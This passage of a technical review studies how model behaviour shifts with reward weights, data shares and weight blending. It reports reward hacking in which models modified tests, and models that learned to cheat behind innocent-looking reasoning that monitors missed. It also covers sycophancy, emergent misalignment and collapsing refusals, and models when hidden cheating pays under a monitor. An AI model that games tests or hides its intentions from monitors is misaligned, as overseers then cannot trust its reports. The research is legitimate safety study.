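Fu and colleagues' own remedy, Preference As Reward (PAR), passes the reward difference between the new answer and a reference answer through the logistic curve. An improvement near a difference of 0 is then worth about 100 times as much as an equal improvement near a difference of 6. After one pass, PAR won 71% of the length-adjusted comparisons. Its best checkpoint was no better than ordinary PPO's, so its advantage was that it left more time to stop training. Fu and colleagues expect reward hacking eventually under any of the methods if training continues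 long enough, so any safe setting has to include the amount of training.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to tamper with a test, a second model can flag this. Developers might then want to penalise the flagged reasoning during training, to discourage the cheating as well as detect it.

Xu recounts OpenAI experiments in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the grader checked only whether tests passed, o3-mini models increasingly learned to modify the tests, and cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. In a related experiment, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor flagged an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The penalised model passed tests honestly more often than the unpenalised one, but it also learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning.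 The monitor caught nearly all of the unpenalised model's cheating but almost none of this hidden cheating.

Xu interprets this as an abrupt shift from open to hidden deception, but acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown. The experiment is another before-and-after comparison, so it shows that the penalty changed the kind of cheating, but not how the outcome depends on the penalty's strength.

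A simple model shows why a threshold is plausible here. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.4, open cheating earns 1, and hidden cheating earns 0.95 because misleading reasoning makes the model slightly less effective. A monitor flags 90% of open cheating, and each flag subtracts λ from the reward, so open cheating earns 1 − 0.9λ on average. Open cheating is the best policy until λ reaches about 0.056, and above that, hidden cheating is best. Honest work is never best, however large the penalty, because hidden cheating always earns 0.95.

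The result is different if the monitor inspects the code and flags 90% of all cheating, whatever the model writes. Hidden cheating then receives the same penalty as open cheating but earns less reward before the penalty. Open cheating is best until λ reaches 0.67, and honest work is best above that. Open cheating disappears in both versions as the penalty rises, so a developer who measures only cheating that the model admits to could not tell which version applies.

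A KL penalty would turn this jump into a crossover and move it. If hidden cheating is a thousandth as common as open cheating in the reference policy and β is 0.01, the log-odds of hidden over open cheating are

z = (0.9λ − 0.05)/0.01 − 6.9.

Hidden and open cheating are equally likely at λ = 0.13 instead of 0.056. Hidden cheating rises from 10% to 90% of all cheating between λ = 0.11 and λ = 0.16, a range that a sweep in steps of 0.1 could easily miss.

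*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar problem, which arose when Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during a training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open shortcuts therefore exaggerated any improvement in behaviour. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

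The Gemini case supports the OpenAI result in a different model, but it also compares only two conditions. Many shortcuts remained visible after the penalty, so the model did not switch completely from open shortcuts to hidden ones. This mixture could come from a smooth crossover, unfinished training, or a complete switch on some kinds of task and none on others. To distinguish these possibilities, Google would need results for individual tasks at several penalty strengths.

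### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In late April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced a rollback and promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts. The company explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

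According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

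Adding any new reward raises its mixing weight from zero and shrinks the share of the existing rewards, so this can happen even if nobody lowers the main reward's weight. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the mixture moved.

Changes that look harmless alone can have a large combined effect without any discontinuity. Suppose the log-odds of a sycophantic answer to a given type of prompt start at −6, and three changes each add 3.

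| Changes included | Log-odds | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.2% |
| One | −3 | 5% |
| Two | 0 | 50% |
| Three | +3 | 95% |

Testing any one change alone would show a sycophancy rate of at most 5%, which a general evaluation might miss. All three together make sycophancy the usual response, although each contributes the same amount on the log-odds scale. OpenAI's usual process carries this risk because it tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. The company evaluated the combined model before launch but had no deployment test for sycophancy.

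Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because of the other results. User approval was a poor check on this problem because the update had also trained the model to earn approval. Xu cites a study of RLHF by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which human evaluators' ratings of a model rose by 9.4 points while its true score fell by 1.8.

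OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the damage quickly, and began restoring the previous model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when user tests look good.

This incident cannot show that behaviour changes abruptly at some threshold weight of user feedback. Several things changed at once, so the thumbs-up reward may have had a large effect, a small one, or an effect only in combination with the other changes. Even if it was the only cause, comparing one model from before the change with one from after would not show at what weight the behaviour changed, or how steeply. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times at each of several weights of the new reward, keeping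 everything else fixed.

Published incidents are also a biased sample. Companies investigate and write about updates that go visibly wrong, but they rarely write about the many reward changes that shift behaviour slightly and as intended. These reports would therefore make abrupt changes look common even if behaviour usually changed gradually.

The successful rollback does not rule out hysteresis either. OpenAI restored a saved copy of the earlier model, which brings back the earlier behaviour whether or not the training process has two thresholds. A test for hysteresis would continue training the sycophantic model while gradually reducing the weight on user feedback, and record the weight at which the sycophancy disappeared.

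## Changing the share of one kind of training data

A developer can also change what training favours by altering the data without changing the objective. Benchmark scores shifted when Xu removed about 200 ambiguous prompts, but that experiment compared only two datasets. Other researchers have varied the share of one kind of data over a wide range, and several of their curves stay flat for a long stretch and then rise or fall steeply.

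### A share acts as a weight on the loss

Most language-model training minimises a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text in its training data. If a fraction r of the examples comes from dataset B and the rest from dataset A, the average loss is

L(r) = (1 − r) · L_A + r · L_B.

This is the mixing-weight formula with losses in place of rewards, so the best model can again jump from one trade-off to another as r rises.

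Real training departs from this formula in several ways. A loss weight of 0.05 applies at every step, but if B is 5% of the data and each batch has four examples, 81% of batches contain nothing from B and the rest are at least a quarter B. If B is a small dataset, raising its share in a run of fixed length also repeats its examples more often. The formula also ignores order, although a model that sees all of B first can end up different from one that sees B throughout.

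### Facts that a model never learns

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into educational web text. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These details were random, so a model could only memorise them. The wording and order of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared. Gu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on these mixtures. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

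A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing from them when they made up 25% of the data or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share but 80% accuracy at a 40% share. When the share was fixed and model size varied, accuracy stayed near zero in small models and then rose quickly to above 60% once the model was large enough. The loss showed the same pattern, so the all-or-nothing scoring of answers did not cause it.

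When biographies made up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter model's training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy remained near zero. At shares above 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the share, as expected if only the number of repetitions mattered. At 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as a power law fitted to larger shares predicted.

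The title calls these changes phase transitions, but the smaller model's curve, measured in steps of 5 percentage points, looks like a continuous change that starts from zero at a threshold. The larger model was tested in steps of 10 points, which are too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep crossover.

### Where a model spends limited capacity

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to a model's limited capacity to store information. A well-trained model should use each unit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most. So it should store no biographies until using capacity for them would lower the loss more than using it to learn a little more about web text.

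Suppose a model has ten units of capacity. The first six units used for web text lower the web loss by 0.5 each, and the last four lower it by only 0.1 each. The model could instead use those four units to store a set of facts, with each unit lowering the loss on the facts by 0.4. In a mixture with a share r of facts, each of those four units lowers the loss on the mixture by 0.1(1 − r) if used for web text and by 0.4r if used for facts.

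| r | Value for web text | Value for facts | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.040 | None |
| 0.19 | 0.081 | 0.076 | None |
| 0.21 | 0.079 | 0.084 | All |
| 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.120 | All |

The two values are equal at r = 0.2, where the best model jumps from storing no facts to storing all of them. More training at r = 0.19 would not lead the model to store the facts, because storing none of them is still the best use of its capacity.

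The jump depends on the four contested units being equally useful for web text. If they lowered the web loss by 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 instead, the facts would win them one at a time, at shares of about 9%, 17%, 23% and 29%. Gu and colleagues assume smoothly diminishing returns, with a web loss of C + A/m^b when web text gets m units of capacity. If p is how often each fact appears within the fact data, a model with total capacity M starts to store facts when

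r · p > (1 − r) · A · b / M^(1+b).

Above this threshold, capacity moves gradually from web text to facts, so even the ideal model has a steep crossover rather than a jump. The crossover is wider when the facts need more capacity. With a threshold of 25% and b = 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues estimated for their web text, the model would store all the facts by the time their share of the training data reached about 26% if they fill 5% of its capacity, or about 31% if they fill 20%.

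The same inequality predicts that the lowest overall frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to M^−(1+b), or M^−1.283, where M is model size. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies, and found the frequency at which each model's accuracy fell below 80%. The measured exponent was −1.152, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer, compared with a predicted 19 times. Published models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed a roughly similar pattern on questions drawn from Wikidata. For these models, the researchers used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears in training data.

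Small pilot runs are unreliable for choosing a data mixture. A developer who tests a 5% share on a small model may see no benefit and discard data that the full-sized model would have learned a lot from.

Because the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, Gu and colleagues tried two ways of raising that frequency without raising the dataset's share. The first was to discard facts at random. A 410-million-parameter model trained with the full set of 1.28 million biographies recalled almost none of them, even at a share of 30%, which was already enough to harm its general abilities. With a random 25% of the biographies, its accuracy was 23.5%, and with 56.25% it was 39.8%. Keeping 62.5% made each biography too rare again, and accuracy fell to near zero, a steeper drop than any in the sweeps of r.

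The second remedy was to add compact versions of the facts, such as a line with only a name, birth date and occupation. On real Wikipedia biographies, with their share of the training data fixed at 10%, adding compact versions equal to a tenth of the original text quadrupled the number of facts learned. Increasing the compact versions to 30% of the original text raised the number twentyfold.

Facts in real datasets differ widely in frequency and difficulty, and each has its own threshold. Gu and colleagues accept that the total amount learned may therefore rise smoothly, even though a model still doesn't learn a particular fact below that fact's threshold.

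### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

If the share of wrong labels is high enough, training may make a model worse than it was at the start. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems when a fraction ρ of the answer key is wrong.

In this setting, a wrong label does harm only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer. If it never does, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues call such a label *inactive*. An *active* wrong label matches a mistake the model makes, so training reinforces the mistake. The effect of a data share in ordinary training doesn't depend on this condition, because the model learns from the text it is given whether or not it would have written it.

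Let z be the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong answer in the key, for a problem with an active wrong label. Early in training, z changes on average at a rate proportional to

γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n.

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the normalised scores on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. γ, which is not a discount factor here, measures how much learning from a correctly labelled problem helps with a mislabelled one. The first term is this help, and the second is the direct push towards the wrong answer. They balance at the critical share

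ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the critical share is one third. The rate of change varies smoothly with ρ, but its sign determines which answer eventually dominates, so the final outcome jumps at ρ_c.

Yang and colleagues also derive a critical share for training with a KL penalty:

(γG_c − βΔ_ref) / (γG_c + G_n),

where Δ_ref is the value of z under the reference policy. According to this formula, a reference policy that favours correct answers makes training less tolerant of wrong labels, which is hard to reconcile with what the penalty does. The formula treats the penalty as a constant push of −βΔ_ref, but a KL penalty pulls z back towards Δ_ref from either side. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a pull of this second kind, equivalent to −β(z − Δ_ref). Substituting it into Yang and colleagues' equation, and treating G_c and G_n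 as constant, makes z settle at

z = Δ_ref + (γG_c + G_n)(ρ_c − ρ)/β.

This is linear in ρ, so the penalty turns the jump into a logistic crossover. The midpoint is at ρ_c + βΔ_ref/(γG_c + G_n), so a good reference policy raises the tolerable share by as much as the other formula lowers it. Yang and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between the two formulas because they kept β at 0.001. With G_c = G_n = 1, γ = 0.5 and Δ_ref = 2, the shift would be about 0.1 percentage points.

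Those experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems. The starting model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, and the trained models scored as follows.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

As the share of active wrong labels rose, accuracy declined slowly up to 70% and then fell below the starting model's. The run with 90% inactive labels had just as few correct labels and still scored 36.2%, so a shortage of correct labels does not explain the fall. The result fits a critical share between 70% and 90%, which would require γG_c to be between 2.3 and 9 times G_n. But Yang and colleagues did not measure the critical share, so the agreement is only qualitative. Their theory also describes early training on the mislabelled problems, whereas the table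 shows final scores on other problems.

They also tested a remedy: replacing a label with the model's most common answer once that answer has been consistent and is becoming more frequent. With 50% active wrong labels, this raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9%. At 90%, the score rose less, from 21.7% to 25.1%.

Rad and colleagues came closer to testing a predicted threshold, for a grader that makes random mistakes about individual responses. Let J be the probability that the grader accepts a correct response minus the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. In their model, the share p of incorrect responses changes at the rate

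−ηJ · p²(1 − p)²/σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Incorrect responses die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If the grader is equally likely to misjudge correct and incorrect responses, the threshold is an error rate of 50%.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems without a KL penalty, running each setting five times. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the test problems. Training raised this to 20.8% with a perfect grader, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

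The direction of change matches the theory on both sides of zero, although −0.1 was the only negative value in the results. The speed does not match, because the equation predicts that, from the same starting accuracy, change at J = −0.1 would be less than a tenth as fast as with a perfect grader, yet the collapse was larger than the change with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may have written longer answers that ran past the length limit and automatically scored zero, which would have lowered the effective J. For positive J, final accuracy varied gradually with J because every run stopped after 1,410 steps. The theory predicts that these runs would all eventually reach the same accuracy.

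### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o models fine-tuned only on insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this *emergent misalignment*. If a small amount of bad data can have such a broad effect, developers need to know how much of a dataset they must check.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the fraction that was bad. They then asked the models 44 questions designed to elicit misbehaviour, and a grader counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the data was bad, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75% and was still mild.

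The model had begun to change at much lower shares of bad data. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and found one that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made it misbehave. In both domains, the feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. One would expect this on the flat part of a logistic curve. The thresholds of 25% and 75% therefore mark where misbehaviour became visible on these questions, and may not correspond to any sudden change in the model.

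The order of the training examples mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on secure code, and about 120 secure examples reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Bad examples still made up 98% of the model's fine-tuning data, far above the 75% that produced misalignment in a mixed dataset.

### The same mixture under different test prompts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. All the harmful recipes were for fish dishes, and none of the harmless ones contained fish. On eight general questions, the models gave no misaligned answers at any of these shares.

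The researchers then rewrote the questions to mention fishing or the sea. When harmful recipes made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. These rates rose with the share of harmful recipes. A developer who used only the general questions would conclude that the threshold lay above 30%, and would miss the misaligned answers to sea-related questions at 20%.

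Dubiński and colleagues ran a fuller sweep, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100% and making up the rest with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the general questions alone and then with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Without the coding prompt, up to 90% insecure code | With it, at 20% | With it, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
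| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, GPT-4o seems to have a threshold above 90% insecure code. With the prompt, most of the increase in misalignment has happened by 20%, and the remaining 70 percentage points of insecure code add less than 3 points of misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning causes both a general shift in behaviour and a shift tied to features of the training prompts. Harmless data reduces the general shift but need not remove the prompt-dependent one. The toy mixture of Alice and Bob rules out prompt-dependent shifts. Such a shift may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment at 75% insecure code when Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of coding request, so the kind of answer could not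 be predicted from the request. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixture, all the coding requests, and only those, were answered with insecure code. The comparison is loose, however, because the two teams also used different questions and graders.

Averaging over questions can also hide thresholds. With the coding prompt, average misalignment across all eight questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it appeared abruptly or peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the differences were larger than chance would explain.

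A misaligned model can also look more fully repaired without the coding prompt than with it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the general questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, which is low but about ten times higher than without it.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that measured rates of *emergent misalignment* depend on which model judges the answers and on the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. It also found that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

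Two datasets with the same share of bad examples can have different effects, even on the same test. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contribute to emergent misalignment and concluded that sorting them into benign and bad is too simple. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied one model and found that the same amount of bad data caused more misalignment when it covered many topics than when it covered only a few. A threshold measured with bad health advice alone could therefore be too high for a dataset whose errors span many subjects.

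## Blending finished models

Changing a data mixture means training again, but a developer with two finished models can combine them directly and try as many shares as time allows. "Blending two policies" can mean several different operations, and the same share s can lead to very different behaviour under each.

### Three kinds of blend

The simplest way to blend policies A and B is to choose one at random for each task, taking B with probability s. The blend's average on any behaviour measure is then (1 − s) times A's average plus s times B's, so it changes linearly with s and cannot have a threshold. However, each task is still handled entirely by one policy. If A never refuses a certain kind of request and B always does, a blend with s = 0.3 refuses 30% of those requests outright and complies with the rest.

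A developer can instead average the policies' output probabilities afresh at every step, such as every token:

π(a | h) = (1 − s) · π_A(a | h) + s · π_B(a | h),

where a is the next action and h is everything that has happened so far. This is not the same as choosing once per task. To reproduce that choice, the share would have to change after every step to

s(h) = s · P_B(h) / [ (1 − s) · P_A(h) + s · P_B(h) ],

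where P_A(h) and P_B(h) are the probabilities that each policy alone would have taken the actions in h. With a fixed share, the blend can keep switching plans. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each policy always completes it by its own method, and any mixture of the two methods fails. Choosing per task succeeds every time. Averaging at each step succeeds with probability (1 − s)^10 + s^10, which is 35% at s = 0.1 and 0.2% at s = 0.5.

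Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities makes the log-odds between any two actions the weighted average of the two policies' log-odds, (1 − s) · z_A + s · z_B, so the probability follows a logistic curve in s. For a single choice between refusing and complying, if A refuses 0.01% of the time and B refuses 99.99%, the blend refuses 2.5% of the time at s = 0.3 and 97.5% at s = 0.7. Averaging the probabilities themselves would give about 30% and 70%.

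Weight interpolation, which averages the parameters, has no such formula. A network's output probabilities change continuously with its parameters, so if the model samples from those probabilities, its behaviour cannot jump as s changes, though it can still have a very steep crossover. If the model always picks the most likely token, its behaviour can jump, because a tiny change in probability can alter which token is most likely.

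### Two safe routes around an obstacle

Vehicles and robots can also be controlled by averaging the policies' commands. Suppose a car approaches a post. Policy A steers the car's centre 2 metres to the left of the post, policy B steers it 2 metres to the right, and the car hits the post if its centre comes within 1 metre. If policy B's share is s, averaging the steering commands puts the centre at −2 + 4s metres, so the car crashes whenever s is between 0.25 and 0.75. The car's position changes in proportion to s, but the collision rate jumps from 0% to 100%.

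The table compares this with choosing a policy once per trip and with choosing again at each of ten steps that move the car 0.2 metres sideways.

| Share of B | Collisions, choosing per trip | Collisions, choosing per step | Collisions, averaging commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 89% | 100% |

At s = 0.5, the car's average position is the same in all three cases, directly in line with the post. Choosing one policy per trip is safe because no single trip takes the car there. The per-step figures assume that each policy keeps steering to its own side wherever the car is. If the policies steered to the nearer side instead, they would soon steer the same way, and the car would crash less often.

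Roboticists know this problem from *shared control*, in which a person and an autonomous system steer a wheelchair, drone or robot together. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) argues that the usual method, a weighted average of the two commands, can turn two safe commands into a collision. This can happen because the average uses only one future path for the person and one for the machine, when each may have several good options. Trautman proposes estimating how likely whole paths are for the person, the machine and their surroundings, then choosing the most likely combination. If the person wants to go left, the machine can then take its second-best route on the left. The paper supports this with theorems and illustrated scenarios, not measured collision rates.

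*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found such collisions in simulation. A robot sometimes hit an obstacle even when the simulated person was nearly optimal, because the person's and the robot's inputs would each have avoided it, but on opposite sides. When the layout allowed a nearly straight path to the goal, collisions happened only if the person's inputs were very noisy. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) heuristically chose a fixed half-and-half blend, the setting that would hit the post in the car example.

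Some commands, such as "up" and "right", cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), which gives this example, blends the probabilities of commands instead. Language models present the same problem, because no token lies halfway between two others.

### Why shared starting weights help

Averaging the parameters of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network outputs u · v · x for an input x. The parameters (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return x, but their average, (0, 0), returns zero for every input. Large networks trained from different random starts can differ in similar ways, because many arrangements of the same internal parts compute the same function.

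Two models fine-tuned from the same starting model usually remain much closer together. If the difference between their parameters, Δ = θ_B − θ_A, is small enough, the scores f that the network converts into probabilities are approximately

f(θ_A + sΔ) ≈ f(θ_A) + s · ∇f(θ_A) · Δ.

These scores then change linearly with s, as they do when a developer averages log-probabilities. A shared start therefore makes the blend less likely to stop working, but still allows a steep logistic crossover from one behaviour to the other.

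*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) gives a guarantee that blending an instruction model and a reasoning model with the same base, in any proportion, produces a loss no higher than the worse model's plus a constant ε. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small. It also limits only loss, so a blend could satisfy it and still switch completely between two behaviours as the proportions change.

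*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple interpolation between the instruction and reasoning versions of Qwen3 models produced working models all along the line between the two. There was reason to doubt that a shared starting point would be enough for this, because the two versions were unusually far apart. The difference between their parameters, relative to the size of one model's parameters, was 7.9% for Qwen3-4B and 3.8% for the 30-billion-parameter versions, compared with 0.55% and 0.64% for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. Randomly discarding half of the differences also destroyed nearly all of the models' language ability.

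### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model's parameters can move before it stops refusing harmful requests. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They moved each model's parameters in random directions, scaling the change to the size of each layer, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

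Each model kept its original level of refusals within a region of parameter space around it, which Peng and colleagues named a *safety basin*. Outside this region, safety appeared to collapse in a single step. The models broke completely once the change exceeded half the size of their parameters. Interpolating from the base version of Llama 2 to its chat version also showed a flat, safe region around the chat model.

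These sweeps had 20 steps per axis, too few to distinguish a jump from a steep crossover. The models always chose the most likely token, so individual answers could switch abruptly even when the probabilities changed smoothly.

Peng and colleagues reported that general capabilities, unlike safety, declined gradually. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, attribute that contrast to the choice of measure. They added random noise to every parameter and scored models by whether they completed tasks. Measured this way, language understanding, mathematics and coding also had basins. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.74 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The same model's curve was smooth when they used a measure based on the likelihood of the text.

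Chen and colleagues do not think scoring answers as right or wrong fully explains the basins, because the wording often changed within a basin while the final answer stayed correct. Basins were also wider in larger models. The basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter version, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version barely had one.

A blend moves a model towards another particular model, so a wide basin in random directions does not guarantee a safe blend. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging directions, even the smallest step they tested destroyed every capability. Moving towards an official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B gave a basin much like the basin in random directions. Moving towards a version fine-tuned on harmful examples quickly destroyed safety but left the other capabilities intact.

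Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found a similar asymmetry. The model stayed safe under large moves along the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version, but only under small moves in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They found that the harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and penalised all perpendicular changes during fine-tuning. Averaged over different amounts of harmful data in the mix, this lowered the rate of unsafe outputs from 21.5% to 4.1%. But random directions are also within half a degree of perpendicular by their measurements, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate fairly large random changes, so being perpendicular cannot be what makes a direction harmful.

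### Blending instruction and reasoning models

The most detailed tests of different blending proportions combine an instruction model, which answers directly, with a reasoning model, which first writes out its thinking and then a marker that ends it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, blended the instruction and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often answers to competition mathematics problems contained the marker, and accuracy on those problems and on an instruction-following test.

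| Share of reasoning model | Answers with the marker | Mathematics accuracy | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 86.6% |

Wu and colleagues divide the blend into three stages. Up to a share of 0.4, answers change but contain no explicit reasoning. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker appears, a change they call a "dramatic phase transition". Above 0.6, answers mainly get longer.

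The curve for the marker that separates deliberation from the answer is consistent with a logistic crossover. The marker's log-odds rise by 4.6 between 0.4 and 0.5, and continuing at that rate would put it in over 99% of answers at 0.6 and practically none at 0.2. Judging by the marker also makes reasoning seem to begin more suddenly than it does. In one example, where the reply had to be one of three set phrases, the 0.4 blend deliberated at length, much as the reasoning model did, but never produced the marker.

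These partial changes of style may help explain the dip in instruction accuracy. At a share of 0.5, the blend scored 14.7 percentage points below the worse of the two original models, much as averaging two good steering commands can cause a crash. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial fall to longer answers, because some instructions limit length.

In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a smooth progression instead. They blended instruction models with reasoning models at two sizes, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to generate training examples for smaller models. As the reasoning model's share rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the larger blend's average answer on a mathematics benchmark grew from 516 tokens to 575, 612, 1,192, 2,141 and finally 3,133. A numerical representation of the answers' content also shifted gradually, and neighbouring blends gave similar answers.

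The two accounts are compatible because one concerns whether the marker is present and the other concerns length, which can keep growing after the style has changed. Wu and colleagues' mathematics answers grew from about 12,700 to 22,800 tokens between shares of 0.6 and 1, while nearly all of them contained the marker. The sample answers in *MI-Distillation* also change style abruptly. They are tidy numbered solutions up to a reasoning share of 0.4 and begin "Okay, let's see" from 0.6. Average length almost doubles over the same interval. The shares were tested in steps of 0.2, which is too coarse to locate the change more precisely, and different problems may switch at different shares, which would smooth the average.

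Lan, Zheng and colleagues support this with a finer sweep, varying the share from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01 and repeating each test 20 times. For the 30-billion-parameter blend, most of the gain on one mathematics competition came between 0.60 and 0.63. On a harder competition it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on the hardest, accuracy began to rise significantly only around 0.69. They suggest that blending resembles stopping partway through the training that turns one model into the other, though they acknowledge this idea has no rigorous mathematical basis.

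A share that works for one model may therefore fail for another. *OckBench* (2025) chose a reasoning share of 0.6 for Qwen3-4B, at the point where stable reasoning begins. In Wu and colleagues' tests of the 30-billion-parameter blend, the marker appeared in only 48% of answers to the mathematics problems at the same share. The result also depends on which parts of the models a developer blends. At a share of 0.8 in the smaller model, leaving the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, out of the blend reduced the marker's frequency from 99.95% to 0.68%. Leaving out the attention layers, which combine information between tokens, hardly changed it.

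### Smooth trade-offs between rewards

Weight interpolation can also replace a sweep of the mixing weight w. *Rewarded soups*, introduced by Ramé and colleagues in 2023, trains one model for each reward from a shared starting model and then averages their parameters. Varying each model's share of the average produced compromises close to those from training a separate model at each w. WARP, a 2024 successor, also averages the trained model with its starting point, trading reward against KL divergence.

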